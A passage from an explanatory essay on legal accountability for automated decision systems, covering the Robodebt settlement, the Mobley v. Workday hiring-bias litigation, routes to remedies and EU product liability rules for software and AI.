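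That evidence helped the victims win much more compensation. In a 2021 settlement, the government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million in compensation. The victims' lawyers appealed after the inquiry, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people registered, which makes the average payment A$3,800. Beach (2026), approving the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". Payments were expected to start at the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Robodebt has cost the government, and therefore taxpayers, more than A$2.4 billion.

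### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

American discrimination law applies to employers, which it defines to include "any agent" of an employer. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate the rejection of candidates to its software. She asked the lawyer for Workday, the vendor in the case, about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers knowing. The employers would not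 have discriminated intentionally, so it seems that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was.

That example is persuasive for a vendor that hides something from the employer, but Mobley's surviving claims allege adverse impact, which does not require intent. The employer could also be liable for adverse impact, so the gap in responsibility is smaller. Still, one employer may have too few records to reveal a pattern that is obvious across thousands of employers, and only the vendor can correct the model for all of them.

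An agent normally acts under somebody's control. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers have this control despite being unable to inspect Workday's scoring rules, because control means the right to intervene, even if they rarely use it. Employers can switch a feature off, audit its results, overrule it or end the contract. Chang would exempt a vendor that merely stores applications without scoring them. Workday says that its customers decide whom to reject, that its tools consider only qualifications and that the claims against it are false.

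The case has grown since 2024. In May 2025, Lin provisionally let people over forty join it as a group. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and a claim that its software treats employment gaps as a sign of disability. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent other applicants in a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Nobody has yet proved discrimination, and Workday has not had to pay damages.

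Workday's best argument is that evidence is missing. It says that nothing shows its AI features scored most of those 15,000 people, and that the data its opponents obtained contain no ages. It adds that applicants report the same silence or rejection from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This last point is weaker than it looks, because most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing from both groups of employers even if the software were biased. Employers made only about one offer for every 13 applications through Workday in 2024, based on figures in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). A useful comparison would need rejection rates by age, with and without the feature.

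### What would have exposed each error earlier?

| Case | Most useful check | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | Disclosure to the magistrate | A poor photograph, and a witness who had not seen the theft |
| Rite Aid | Testing in use | The same face in 130 stores within a week |
| Dutch benefits | Explanation to parents, and an audit by nationality | Trivial grounds for huge debts, and unequal scrutiny |
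| Robodebt | Disclosure of the method and the legal advice | Annual income divided by 26, without legal authority |
| Workday | Disclosure to applicants, and an audit by age | Who received a score, and whether older people did worse |

Explaining the model would have been of limited help in most of these cases. Nobody needed to know how a neural network had measured Williams's face, and Robodebt had no model to explain. In the Dutch case, parents needed to know the reason for the debt more than the reason for the investigation. Workday is the most likely exception, because an explanation could show whether an applicant's score depended on a gap in employment. New York City's hiring audits would not settle the age claim against Workday, because they do not have to cover age.

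Exposing a flawed method did not always stop officials from using it, so someone also had to be able to make them stop. The Australian government kept using averaging for more than two years after tribunal members had rejected it, and British police chiefs went back to a threshold they knew was biased.

### Four routes to a remedy

A regulator can investigate without waiting for a victim to discover the system, which was essential in Rite Aid's case because the system was secret. It can also change a company's practices in every branch. But its fines or bans may bring the victims nothing, and its priorities can change with the government. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early in the case and later deleted the guidance it had cited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. An order of April 2025 then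 directed federal agencies to stop pursuing adverse impact claims. Changing priorities are a particular risk under laws such as Colorado's, which only the attorney general can enforce.

A private lawsuit can win compensation for the victim and force the other side to hand over documents. In Detroit, a lawsuit also led to better rules than the police had written for themselves. However, the victim has to know whom to sue and find a lawyer willing to take the case. Few people would hire one to recover A$3,800, so large groups with small losses depend on class actions. If Workday succeeds in breaking up the group, most of the 15,000 will probably never have a hearing. Settlements also leave the legal question open for the next victim, and a favourable ruling can come too late to help, as it did for Francisco Arteaga.

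Public inquiries are best at finding out who knew what. They can question ministers and obtain advice that a government would fight to keep out of a lawsuit. But an inquiry cannot order compensation, and governments usually set one up only after a scandal has harmed thousands, so a single wrongful arrest will not lead to one. In Australia, a lawsuit followed by an inquiry worked better than either would have alone, because the inquiry found evidence that the lawyers could then use to reopen their settlement.

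None of the five cases seems to have led to a criminal conviction. Dutch prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to investigate the tax authority, partly because the state is immune from prosecution for such acts. They also saw no sign that individual officials had committed crimes. A criminal court has to find a particular person guilty, which is difficult when one person designed a rule, another bought the software and hundreds of others sent the letters. Australia's anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

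The threat of prosecution might make officials more careful, but it would also encourage them to hide mistakes. Prosecution is most justified when someone continued a scheme they knew was unlawful. For ordinary errors, a civil claim against the organisation is fairer to staff and more likely to compensate the victim.

### Europe's new product liability rules

Suing a software maker in the EU should soon become easier. EU countries must put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

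Even so, proving a defect in a complex model could be impossible from outside. The directive helps in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
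- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, so a disclaimer like the one Rite Aid received would not protect it.

The directive is much less useful for the errors in this section, because it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data. Discrimination, a lost job or a false debt does not count by itself. A shopper who developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder after a false match could bring a claim, but humiliation would not be enough. The shopper would also have to show that the false match was a defect. The manufacturer could reply that all face recognition systems make errors, and that a system with one false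 alert in 6,000 faces is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The directive generally does not apply to deployers unless they substantially modify the product.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. It covered fault-based claims, including claims against deployers and claims for any harm that national law recognises, such as discrimination. A court could have ordered the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If the claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty and that the system's output had caused the harm, the court could have presumed that the breach had led to the output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

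Under the proposal, claimants would still have had to prove fault. Its main benefit for someone like Mobley would have been access to records. European equality law already makes an employer disprove discrimination once a rejected applicant presents facts that suggest it, and the GDPR allows compensation for unlawful use of personal data. But those facts are usually in the employer's or developer's files, and national rules of evidence still determine whether an applicant can see them.
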